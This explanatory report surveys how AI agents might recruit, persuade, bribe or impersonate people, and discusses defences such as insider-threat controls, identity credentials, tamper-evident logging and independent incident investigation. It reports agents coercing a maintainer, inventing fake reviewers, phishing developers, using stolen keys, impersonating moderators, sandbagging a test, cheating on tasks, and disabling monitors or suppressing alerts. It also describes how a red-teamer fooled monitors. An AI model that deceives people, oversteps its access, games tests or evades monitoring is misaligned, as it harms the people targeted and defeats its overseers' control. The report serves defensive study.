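In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for new and striking failures in simulations, and they warn against reading much into the failure rates. In one group of cases, a model coached a person to disclose confidential information. Like bribery, this encourages someone to breach a duty, but Lynch and colleagues present it as coaching whistleblowers, not as buying their help.

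They also mention a real incident in which the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was coercion but not quite blackmail, because the agent did the damage first instead of threatening it. The attack also didn't require a contrived inbox, only a refusal from the maintainer and an agent that could publish online.

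### Persuasion

The strongest evidence that AI can influence people comes from experiments in which researchers told it to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation in which an AI or a human tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with the changes among people who had chatted about something non-political.

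| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so an AI willing to make things up might lose little by doing so.

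In a final experiment, the AI also persuaded people to donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier complaint that persuasion experiments ask people to give up very little still applies, since nobody could lose more than a pound. Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months.

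These people had agreed to take part in a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 Americans a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

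The chatbot raised the subject of its hidden arguments in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never encountered it, even after the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. Users also seemed to sense that something was off, as they rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

These results offer only limited reassurance about an AI that seeks help from a particular person. Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, whereas an agent that works with someone every day could raise any subject. It might also need only one person, so a small average effect across thousands of people is weak evidence about its chances. But in the same experiment, the open conversation worked far better, and people who had it were much more likely to say that the chatbot was trying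 to persuade them. An AI that wanted a strong effect might therefore have to accept a greater risk that the person would notice and report it.

Neither experiment asked anyone to break a rule, share a secret or risk a job. Someone may change their opinion about economic policy in 14 minutes because doing so has no consequences for them, but still refuse to give a password to an eloquent stranger.

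### No known case of a bribe

There seems to be no documented case of an AI offering a person a bribe, in a test or outside one, although little-known work may contain an example. Bribery therefore has the least evidence of the four routes.

The closest example to bribery comes from a staged test in *Trilemma* (2026), in which AI agents represented different employees who each wanted to avoid the same assignment. In 31 of 180 cases, an agent offered the other employee's agent a favour, such as reviewing some work later. Few of these offers depended on the other side taking the assignment, and an agent cited an offer as a reason for taking it in only one run. Most of the offers were ordinary goodwill between colleagues. They would become bribery only if an agent accepted something in return for neglecting the employee it represented.

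Before the Hugging Face attack, the recruiters on OpenAI's message board also got other agents to act against their assignments, but they appealed to the good of the group and offered no payment.

A realistic test of whether AI systems would bribe people would be very hard to run ethically, so the lack of evidence does not show that they are unwilling or unable to do it. Researchers would have to tempt someone to betray an employer, and they could not ask for informed consent without giving the test away. Anyone who accepted could lose their job, and the researchers might have to report them for misconduct. In many countries, even making the offer could be a crime.

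Safer tests can answer only part of the question. Researchers could use existing methods to put an agent in a simulated company, with another AI playing the employees, and see whether the agent ever offered a bribe to complete its task. This would harm no one, but it would not show whether real people would accept the bribe. Tests on volunteers who knew they were playing a game would not show this either, because the volunteers would have nothing at stake.

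### Protecting people who hold access

Organisations already have ways to limit the damage from a bribed employee, and most of them work whether the briber is a person or an AI. Two-person approval, for example, requires two people to agree before a sensitive action takes effect. If 1 percent of employees would accept a bribe and their decisions were independent, both members would accept in only 1 pair in 10,000. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so the protection is weaker. Involving a second person also adds another chance that someone will report the bribe.

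Separation of duties divides one process among people with different jobs. For example, the employee who adds a new supplier to the accounts should not also be able to pay it. A bribed employee could then complete only one part of a fraud. This is harder for a small company, where the same person may do both jobs. Neither measure stops someone from passing on information they can already read. The defenses against that are least privilege, which means giving employees only the access their jobs require, and requiring a physical security key to log in, so that a password is useless on its own.

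Reporting channels matter most against an AI that approaches many people. Each employee sees only one strange offer and may delete it, but a security team that receives several reports can recognise a campaign and warn everyone else. If the targets work for different companies, the companies have to share their reports. People who have already taken a small payment also need a way to come forward without being automatically fired, because the fear of losing their job may otherwise keep them working for the briber.

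If an employee reports a payment from an AI, investigators can find other recipients by asking the bank who else received money from the same account. This works less well if the payments went through anonymous accounts, and it doesn't work if the AI offered a favour instead of money or never paid what it promised.

Insider-threat programmes look for signs that someone with legitimate access is misusing it, such as an employee who starts copying files unrelated to their work. Very few employees are corrupt, so most of the people flagged are likely to be innocent. Suppose one person in a company of 1,000 has taken a bribe, and a monitoring system flags 90 percent of corrupt employees and 2 percent of honest ones. It will probably flag the guilty person, but also about 20 innocent people. A flag should therefore lead to a discreet check, not an accusation. Such programmes can also help staff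 who are in debt or other trouble, which makes a bribe less tempting.

Companies that use agents can also control the agents' contact with staff. An agent that schedules meetings doesn't need to read private messages that could contain material for blackmail. A company can keep copies of everything its agents send to employees, and extend its approval rules for unusual payments to cover promises and favours.

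Platforms that let agents hire people need different rules, because most of their workers hold no position of trust that a bribe could corrupt. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple filters for suspicious jobs, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. But they wrote the filters after studying and labelling those same listings, so the filters would probably do worse on new ones, especially if dishonest clients learned to word their jobs differently.

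They also propose requiring clients to disclose whether they are software, and to either pay for completed work or formally reject it before closing a job. Workers currently face more scrutiny than clients. In YeckehZaare's sample, clients asked for something that identified the worker in 31 percent of tasks, while workers had no dependable way to find out who or what the client was. Because clients can lie about whether they are software, the platform would have to verify what they disclose, for instance by requiring a named person whose identity has been checked to answer for every agent that hires.

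## Impersonation: passing as a person or as an authorised account

An AI does not need to bribe an employee who believes its request comes from their manager. Impersonation can cost very little, and the employee who helps may be honest.

### Four kinds of impersonation

Suppose an agent wants a company's accounts clerk to pay a false invoice. It could pass as human by writing to the clerk as an invented sales representative from a supplier. This exploits the ordinary assumption that anyone who writes like a person is one. Or it could pose as a particular person, such as the finance director, and exploit the clerk's trust in the director or reluctance to question them.

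The AI could also log in to a company's payment system with a clerk's password. It would not need to convince anyone, because the system treats whoever has the password as the clerk. If the company has an AI purchasing agent, the misaligned AI could pose as that agent and send an order to the payment software. This exploits the way programs accept instructions from other programs they recognise.

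A check that stops one kind of impersonation may do nothing about the others. If the clerk telephoned the real finance director, they would learn that the order came from an impostor. But the clerk would have no reason to telephone if the order came from the clerk's own account. A login that criminals cannot steal would protect the account, but the clerk could still use it to make a payment they believed the director wanted. A test that only humans can pass would not help the payment software recognise the purchasing agent, since the genuine agent would fail it too.

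### What human criminals have done

The cases in this part are good evidence that impersonation works, but because people were in charge in all of them, they are no evidence that an AI would choose it.

One of the best-documented frauds with AI-made video took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but stopped worrying after joining a video conference with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. No one else was on the call. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about US$25 million in total, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

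Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, and that the fake colleagues hardly interacted with the employee. The criminals therefore did not need fakes that could answer questions. The employee had already noticed a problem, but seeing a group of familiar faces was enough to settle those doubts.

In its internet crime report for 2025, the FBI recorded just over 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with reported losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 percent of all losses in the report. The true figure could be higher, because some victims never learn that a voice was artificial, or lower, because others may blame AI for a fraud that a person carried out unaided. The total also covers uses of AI other than impersonation, such as writing advertisements for fake investments.

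Criminals use fake video calls to steal access as well as money. OECD's *AI Deepfake Zoom Scams Target Crypto Community, Leading to Account Thefts* (2025), a short AI-written summary of news reports, describes victims who saw what looked like people they trusted on a call, installed malware and lost their accounts. OpenAI investigators have also described covert political campaigns, linked to China, that used AI to pose as Americans online and influence opinion on subjects such as data centres.

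The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used both invented people and real employees' accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they first infected one engineer's computer in June. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who their colleagues were. In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, in the name of a made-up company.

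*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a supposed human resources representative of the false employer shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. The engineer also had a video call with a supposed chief executive. The interviewers then asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware, onto a work computer.

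On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty several of the exchange's wallets. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it. By 3 November, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money.

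AI played a smaller part in this than some headlines suggested. Binance has not said that AI generated the interviewers' faces or voices, and actors could have played them. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool. Nothing suggests that the tool had aims of its own. The attackers reached it through a genuine employee's computer, so, like other systems, it accepted them as an authorised user. An investigator whom Greig quotes said that the laundering, which moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably ordinary automation under human supervision.

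### Whether people can tell

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked 284 people to chat by text with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of its conversations, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The model achieved that result after researchers told it to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang. Without this instruction, it won only 36 percent of the time. This is only slightly reassuring, because an agent can write its own persona and GPT-4.5 is now several generations old.

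The largest body of evidence on other media is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues that combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right about 52 percent of the time for text, 57 percent for video and 62 percent for audio. The results varied so much between studies that none of these averages was reliably better than guessing. Training and other aids raised overall accuracy to only about 65 percent.

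A familiar voice is also weak evidence of who is speaking. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid cloned the voices of 220 people for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real person to be the same speaker about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time.

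Fakes may be easier or harder to detect in a real fraud than in these experiments. The participants knew that some of what they saw or heard might be artificial, whereas a clerk on a routine call has no such warning. But a clerk can question the caller, unlike someone listening to a recording. Most of the studies in the review also used older technology than criminals have now. An organisation would be unwise to rely on its staff to recognise fakes by sight or sound.

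### What agents have done without instructions

In most demonstrations of AI impersonation, somebody told the AI to do it. Even in the TaskRabbit test, where GPT-4 made up the claim that it had a vision impairment, the testers had supplied its false name.

The clearest case of unprompted impersonation by an agent comes from AISI's tests in July 2026, where an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 invented people to argue for its malicious code. It first researched the maintainers of the software project it was targeting. According to The Decoder, one fake account then claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the supposedly independent review. Each account made the other more believable, since reviewers give weight to a second opinion.

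The agent also approached real developers directly. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* mentions phishing emails, which trick people into giving up access or running harmful software. When somebody publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also considered starting again under a new identity, but seems not to have done so.

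AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not forbidden deception either, because it assumed that models trained to behave well would not need the instruction. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. This makes the agent's intentions harder to judge, but the maintainer faced false reviewers regardless of what the agent understood.

Reports about the German wiki disagree on whether OpenAI's agents posed as moderators or only discussed it. Ars Technica describes posts that shared possible ways to do it, which would be planning. But the researchers' original report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, has a section headed "The agents impersonate the site moderators", and a co-author quoted by Mowshowitz lists impersonation among the agents' actions. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents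 Took Over a German Message Board* describes a username that looked almost identical to a moderator's. The agents therefore seem to have both discussed impersonating moderators and done it.

A copied name was probably meant to make an edit look official to anyone reading the site's history, since it would not have carried a moderator's powers. Other names are harder to interpret. Fortune reports that one agent called itself "OpenAIResearcher", which could be a false claim to be on OpenAI's staff or a description of an OpenAI agent doing research.

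Agents have used other people's accounts more often than they have posed as invented people. The Hugging Face attack relied heavily on stolen credentials. According to Fortune, Kenneth DeGraff, a researcher who looked for further traces of OpenAI's agents, found that some had searched the web for exposed keys and used them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. Someone had left one of the keys on an obscure code-sharing page. Requests made with a key would have appeared to come from its owner.

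In Irregular's staged test at the fictional company MegaCorp, an agent deceived the company's software, rather than a colleague, by posing as an administrator. There is much less evidence of agents posing as their own users or as named colleagues in messages to people. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) mentions "borrowed identities" in the mathematician Hannah Fry's experiment with an agent called Cass, but a single agent cannot show how common such behaviour is.

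Impersonation is also hard to define for AI personal assistants, because many send emails from their users' accounts with permission, and recipients may wrongly assume that the users wrote them. This is fairly harmless when the assistant confirms a dentist's appointment, but it becomes full impersonation when the assistant uses the account to promise or request something the user never authorised.

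### When an agent is the one deceived

An agent that takes orders by message has to decide who sent them. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that recognised their owners by a display name and user number on the chat service Discord, without any cryptographic proof. Someone who knew an owner's name could pose as the owner in a new channel. Impersonation was often unnecessary, because the agents obeyed strangers in most cases where the request did not look obviously harmful.

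These impostors were people, but another AI could send the same messages. A misaligned AI might find it easier to trick an existing agent into using its access than to obtain its own. The deceived agent would act through its genuine account, so the company's records would show an authorised agent acting.

Agents also have trouble recognising each other. In early 2026 the hacker Jameson O'Reilly found that a public database contained the key for every agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that anyone with those keys could "fully impersonate any agent on the platform". People could also pass as agents without stealing a key. According to iAfrica, John Hammond of the security company Huntress said that the site's lack of authentication made it impossible to verify whether a human or an AI had written a post.

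### Checking a person or an account

The simplest defence against someone posing as a known person is to call that person back. An employee who gets an unusual request ends the conversation and rings a number from the company directory. This works because a criminal who controls what the employee sees and hears usually doesn't control the real person's phone. Such a call would probably have saved Arup $25 million. Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also work. In 2024 a caller imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive hung up when an executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier.

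Calling back fails if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message, or if the criminal has taken over the real number. It also requires managers who don't punish staff for delaying an urgent order. It doesn't work against invented people, who have no trusted number to call. The Binance engineer would instead have had to check whether the company existed. The maintainer in the AISI case did better by judging the code instead of the people recommending it.

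The strongest common defence for accounts is a login that cannot be phished, such as a passkey or physical security key. The user's device stores a secret and never reveals it. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device uses the secret to sign a reply that is valid only for that website's address. A lookalike site has a different address, so a reply it obtains will not open the real account. The user never sees the secret, so they cannot be tricked into giving it away.

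Such logins are much weaker if an attacker already controls the user's computer, as at Binance, because the attacker can act after the genuine user has logged in. They also do little to protect the keys that programs use, which often work for anyone who copies them. An attacker might also avoid the login by persuading a help desk that the account's owner has lost their device. The company would then need to call the owner back to check, so the two defences work best together.

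Banks and other services often check identity by comparing the photograph on an official document with the customer's face on camera. A liveness check looks for signs that a real person is present, for instance by asking them to turn their head, so that someone can't pass by holding up a picture. Models still struggled with identity checks when AISI tested them in spring 2025, but a liveness check can fail if someone feeds it generated video in place of the camera image. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), another AI-written summary, mentions tools for sale that fake faces and voices to get past security.

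An AI might also hire a person to show their own face and passport and then hand over the account, so nothing would need to be faked.

### Proving that someone is human

Showing a passport to every website would destroy anonymity online. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, would first verify that someone is human and does not already hold one of its credentials, perhaps by meeting them in person or checking a document that is hard to forge. It would then give them a digital credential to keep on their phone.

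To open an account, the person would give the website a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, without showing the credential itself. The proof would include a code that is always the same for that person on that website, so the website could refuse them a second account. The code would be different on every other website, so two websites could not tell from their codes that they had the same user. The issuer could not see where anyone had used the credential.

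Personhood credentials limit large numbers of fake identities much better than they limit one or two. OpenAI's agents used about 3,700 names on the German wiki. If the wiki had required a credential for each name, the agents would have needed about 3,700 people to lend them one, which would have cost about $74,000 at $20 each. At the same price, two false reviewers, like those in the AISI case, would have cost only $40. A credential also doesn't show that its holder is honest or has any authority, so a human fraudster posing as a finance director would pass.

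Privacy campaigners have reason to be suspicious of proof-of-personhood schemes. Websites that require proof of personhood may soon require a name as well, and whoever conducts the original check may keep sensitive records. World, a company that issues proof of personhood, scans people's irises to stop anyone signing up twice. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in the country.

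A second objection is that if important websites required a credential, people who couldn't get one would lose access. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have no smartphone or cannot safely approach their government. An issuer could also refuse or withdraw credentials for political reasons, which would give it great power over who can speak online.

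Defenders of credentials reply that the alternatives may be worse for privacy. If websites cannot tell people from AI, many will demand a passport or watch their users' behaviour more closely. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls access and people can choose one they trust. Websites could also offer other ways to gain access, or ask for a credential only where large numbers of false accounts would do real damage.

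These are reasonable replies, but they weaken the protection. If each of five issuers gives a person one credential, that person can hold five, unless the issuers compare records, which reduces privacy. Any alternative way for people without documents to get a credential is also one an AI might use. A petition site might accept these weaknesses, because a few false signatures change little. Credentials are less suited to guarding a company's payment system, where even one false user is unacceptable and the company needs to know exactly who is asking.

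### Identifying agents and making them disclose themselves

A personhood check would also turn away agents doing legitimate work, such as an assistant booking a train. Alan Chan and colleagues suggest in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system could have an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it and whether it has caused incidents before. A website's operators could then treat known agents differently from unknown ones. They would also know whom to contact if something went wrong, which would have helped the German wiki's moderator.

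An identifier is useful only if an impostor cannot copy it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems that let someone log in to one website through an account at another. The user would sign a digital statement that names the agent and lists what it may do. A shop could check the signature and see that this agent may spend up to, say, $100 on the user's behalf. The agent would use its own credential instead of the user's password, so the shop's records would distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

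This would help against an outsider posing as a company's purchasing agent. It would help less if the genuine agent misused its own permission, or if someone stole the agent's credential, as anyone could have done on Moltbook. A misaligned AI could also leave off its identifier and pass as human. It would have a reason to identify itself only on websites that gave unidentified visitors less access, and those limits would also affect people who want to stay anonymous. Identifiers also raise a smaller privacy problem, because one that can be traced to a user could reveal everything the user's assistant does. Websites could instead see only a number, while a company holds the user's name and reveals it only after an incident.

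Some laws restrict passing an AI off as a person. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act has broader transparency rules, due to apply from August 2026. They require providers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and require those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

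Disclosure laws cannot make a misaligned AI honest, because they bind the companies and people running it, who may not know what it is doing. For three days, AISI did not know what its agent was doing. California's rule would also miss many relevant cases, since it covers sales and votes, and a request to approve code is neither. But disclosure laws do give developers a reason to train models to admit that they are AIs, and to test whether they do. If most agents come to identify themselves, companies can instruct their own agents to do the same and treat any that claims to be human as a warning sign. Someone outside the company, such as a maintainer who receives a friendly message from a made-up reviewer, can use the law only after finding out that the reviewer was an AI and who was running it.

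## Logging, investigation and disclosure when an AI oversteps

Most of the defences described so far work against only one route. Calling a colleague back to check a request is real, for example, doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a software flaw. Whichever route an agent takes, somebody has to notice, stop the agent, find out why it acted as it did and tell the people affected. In the 2026 cases, even noticing often took days or months.

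### What a record can show

The developer running an agent can store a nearly complete record of its work: the instructions it received, each command and its result, and any reasoning it wrote in between. Network equipment also logs where traffic went, and a cloud provider's bills list the machines someone rented.

People read only a tiny part of the transcripts. Usually an AI monitor goes through them and passes anything suspicious to a person. Some monitors work live and can block an action, while others review transcripts afterwards. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find its four break-ins, according to The Next Web. If a scan of that size wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000, staff would be searching through about 48,000 false alarms for the four real cases.

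Someone also has to read the record in time. The transcripts of Claude's January break-in later helped Anthropic understand the model's behaviour, but nobody at the company recognised the break-in until August, far too late for the affected organisations to shut Claude out. Reading the record promptly isn't always enough. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to the agents' message board but advised that the test could continue. A company therefore needs to decide in advance which findings should stop a test and who has the authority to stop it.

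Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, it also erased the messages that agents had left there. Cutting off the agents and copying everything before rebuilding would have been better, though engineers with a crashed system will naturally want to repair it first. After the attack, OpenAI made the experimental model that was mainly responsible unavailable even to its own researchers. This prevents the model from doing the same thing again, but also means that nobody can put it back in a similar situation to see what it does.

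A log is much less useful if the agent can alter it. The basic precaution is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones, and where the agent has no account. The log can also store a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If anyone changed an old entry, its code and all the later ones would no longer match.

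These measures protect an entry only after the system has stored it, so they don't help if the entry was already false. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The best check is to compare independent records. According to Redwood Research, which took part in the outside investigation, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the agents involved, but that most of the transcripts had small gaps.

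### Could a rogue deployment survive inside an AI company?

METR published its study of possible rogue deployments in May 2026, before most of these incidents came to light. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR examined each company as a whole, including its monitoring, to assess whether agents there could start a rogue deployment, whereas safety assessments usually examine one model at its public release.

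It first examined whether agents had the means. They could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. 80,000 Hours reports that in one test, METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting round the company's monitoring, and the models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

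The most likely motive, as described earlier, was simply to finish a task or appear to finish it. On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Some agents also hid what they had done. One found the answer key to its test and made its own answer worse because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

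The METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile version of Claude, to study what opportunities such an AI would have. Rein found gaps in what the monitors covered, and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring Rein's own notes, and METR thinks that monitors with access to them would have caught Rein almost immediately. The models of the time had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, so an AI making the same plans would have left similar notes where a monitor could read them.

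Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude would probably get away with any single action, but that Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or at most weeks, if it tried to achieve much. Both can be true because the risk of detection adds up. If a monitor has a 2 percent chance of catching each suspicious action, the chance that it catches the agent at least once is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, after 10 actions and about 87 percent after 100. This assumes that each action carries a separate risk, so it wouldn't apply to an agent with a trick that fooled the monitor every time, which could take 100 actions almost as safely as one.

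METR concluded that agents could start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Rein expected the company to find and undo most of the damage afterwards. This is fairly reassuring, but only if the company knows there is something to investigate. OpenAI's agents were already using unauthorised message boards when METR published its findings, and the company didn't understand how much they were communicating until after July's attack.

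METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months, and some later evidence supports this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its new model, Astra, could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. METR judged that disabling monitors would be very hard for the AI models of early 2026, and it would be risky to assume that this still holds.

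### Treating an AI as an insider

Organisations have long had to deal with trusted people who misuse their access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute propose applying this experience to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity". An organisation shows trust, in their account, by giving access to things it values. The agents that misused OpenAI's package store would arguably count as insiders under the broader definition, since OpenAI had given them credentials for it.

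Personnel security begins before hiring, when an employer may check a person's identity, work history and criminal record. Martin and Mercer suggest that a model's published test results could serve as a rough CV, and that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep a record of the model's past wrongdoing. Once a person has access, the employer relies on monitoring and reporting channels, as it does against bribery. For AI, models from several suppliers could check each other's work.

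The insider-threat measures that transfer best to AI agents are those applied after access is granted, because they don't require anyone to understand the insider's mind. One is a regular review of permissions. Employees who change jobs often keep their old access because nobody cancels it, and an agent could accumulate permissions the same way. Another is two-person approval. According to 80,000 Hours, by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights, and Google DeepMind planned to do the same. Without such a rule, an agent running with one employee's permissions might be able to reach the weights by itself.

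The comparison with human insiders is weaker for vetting before access is granted. An AI has no debts or suspicious associates to investigate. Security staff still struggle to predict who will turn against an employer, despite more than a century of psychological research on people, and nobody has a comparable body of knowledge about AI. However, a developer can put a model through the same temptation thousands of times, which would be impossible with a job applicant.

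Fear of dismissal or prison may deter a dishonest employee, but it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable. Martin and Mercer therefore aim deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate an AI, which does little to stop an AI that misbehaves for its own reasons.

The largest difference between a misbehaving AI and a dishonest employee is probably that the AI has copies. A company can dismiss one dishonest person, but if it runs 10,000 copies of a model with a dangerous tendency, every copy may have it, and stopping one leaves the others running. A monitor that runs on the same model may share the tendency too. AI companies still tend to use their own models as monitors, partly because it is difficult to get permission to use a competitor's. They can test whether such a monitor reports misbehaviour by slipping invented examples into the transcripts it reads. But a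 monitor that recognised the invented examples could pass the test by reporting only those, so it would be useful to add a monitor that runs on another supplier's model.

The AI agents of 2026 looked for one another without being asked, and an insider programme that examined each agent separately could miss what they were doing together. One part of the paper is therefore out of date. In 2025, Martin and Mercer considered AI systems fundamentally less social than people, because they worked in teams only when humans assigned them to one.

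### Who gets to investigate

Finding out why an agent acted as it did takes more than a record of its actions. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR said that to investigate such an incident fully, investigators would have to establish how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also have to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

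OpenAI then invited the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research on narrower terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. The last, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had contributed to the attack. The answer shifted some of the blame to the test's developers, but it was also one of the most useful findings for anyone who designs tests.

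The agreement excluded the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly the agents had compromised its systems, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in to its own research systems after 13 July. The table compares the access METR had asked for with what the investigators received.

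| Access on METR's list | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the experimental model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reproduce the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
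| Retrain without parts of the data, to test their influence | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

In some respects, OpenAI was more generous than its original terms required. The first visit was planned for two days and covered about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more material, which led them to revise much of the report. They say OpenAI shared the transcripts unredacted and its staff were forthcoming. The published report was also unflattering to the company.

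Critics still doubted that anyone could be independent under such terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that the investigators had access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and would want to stay on good terms with the company. He called for dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they needed.

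The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge part of this. They write that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell how much difference it made, which is the main problem with an arrangement that depends on goodwill.

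Some critics want investigators of AI incidents to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand records whether or not an airline cooperates. Manufacturers help it establish the facts but don't write its conclusions. Nobody can use its official report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies risk less by being candid.

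A similar body for AI would solve the problem of permission, but would still face a large volume of records. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, semi-jokingly calls their work a "slop-vestigation" because they relied so heavily on AI to read the records. A public investigator could use models from a different developer to reduce the risk of being misled, but would still need staff who can find a model's mistakes. It would also have to protect trade secrets, since transcripts and training data can reveal how a company builds its models.

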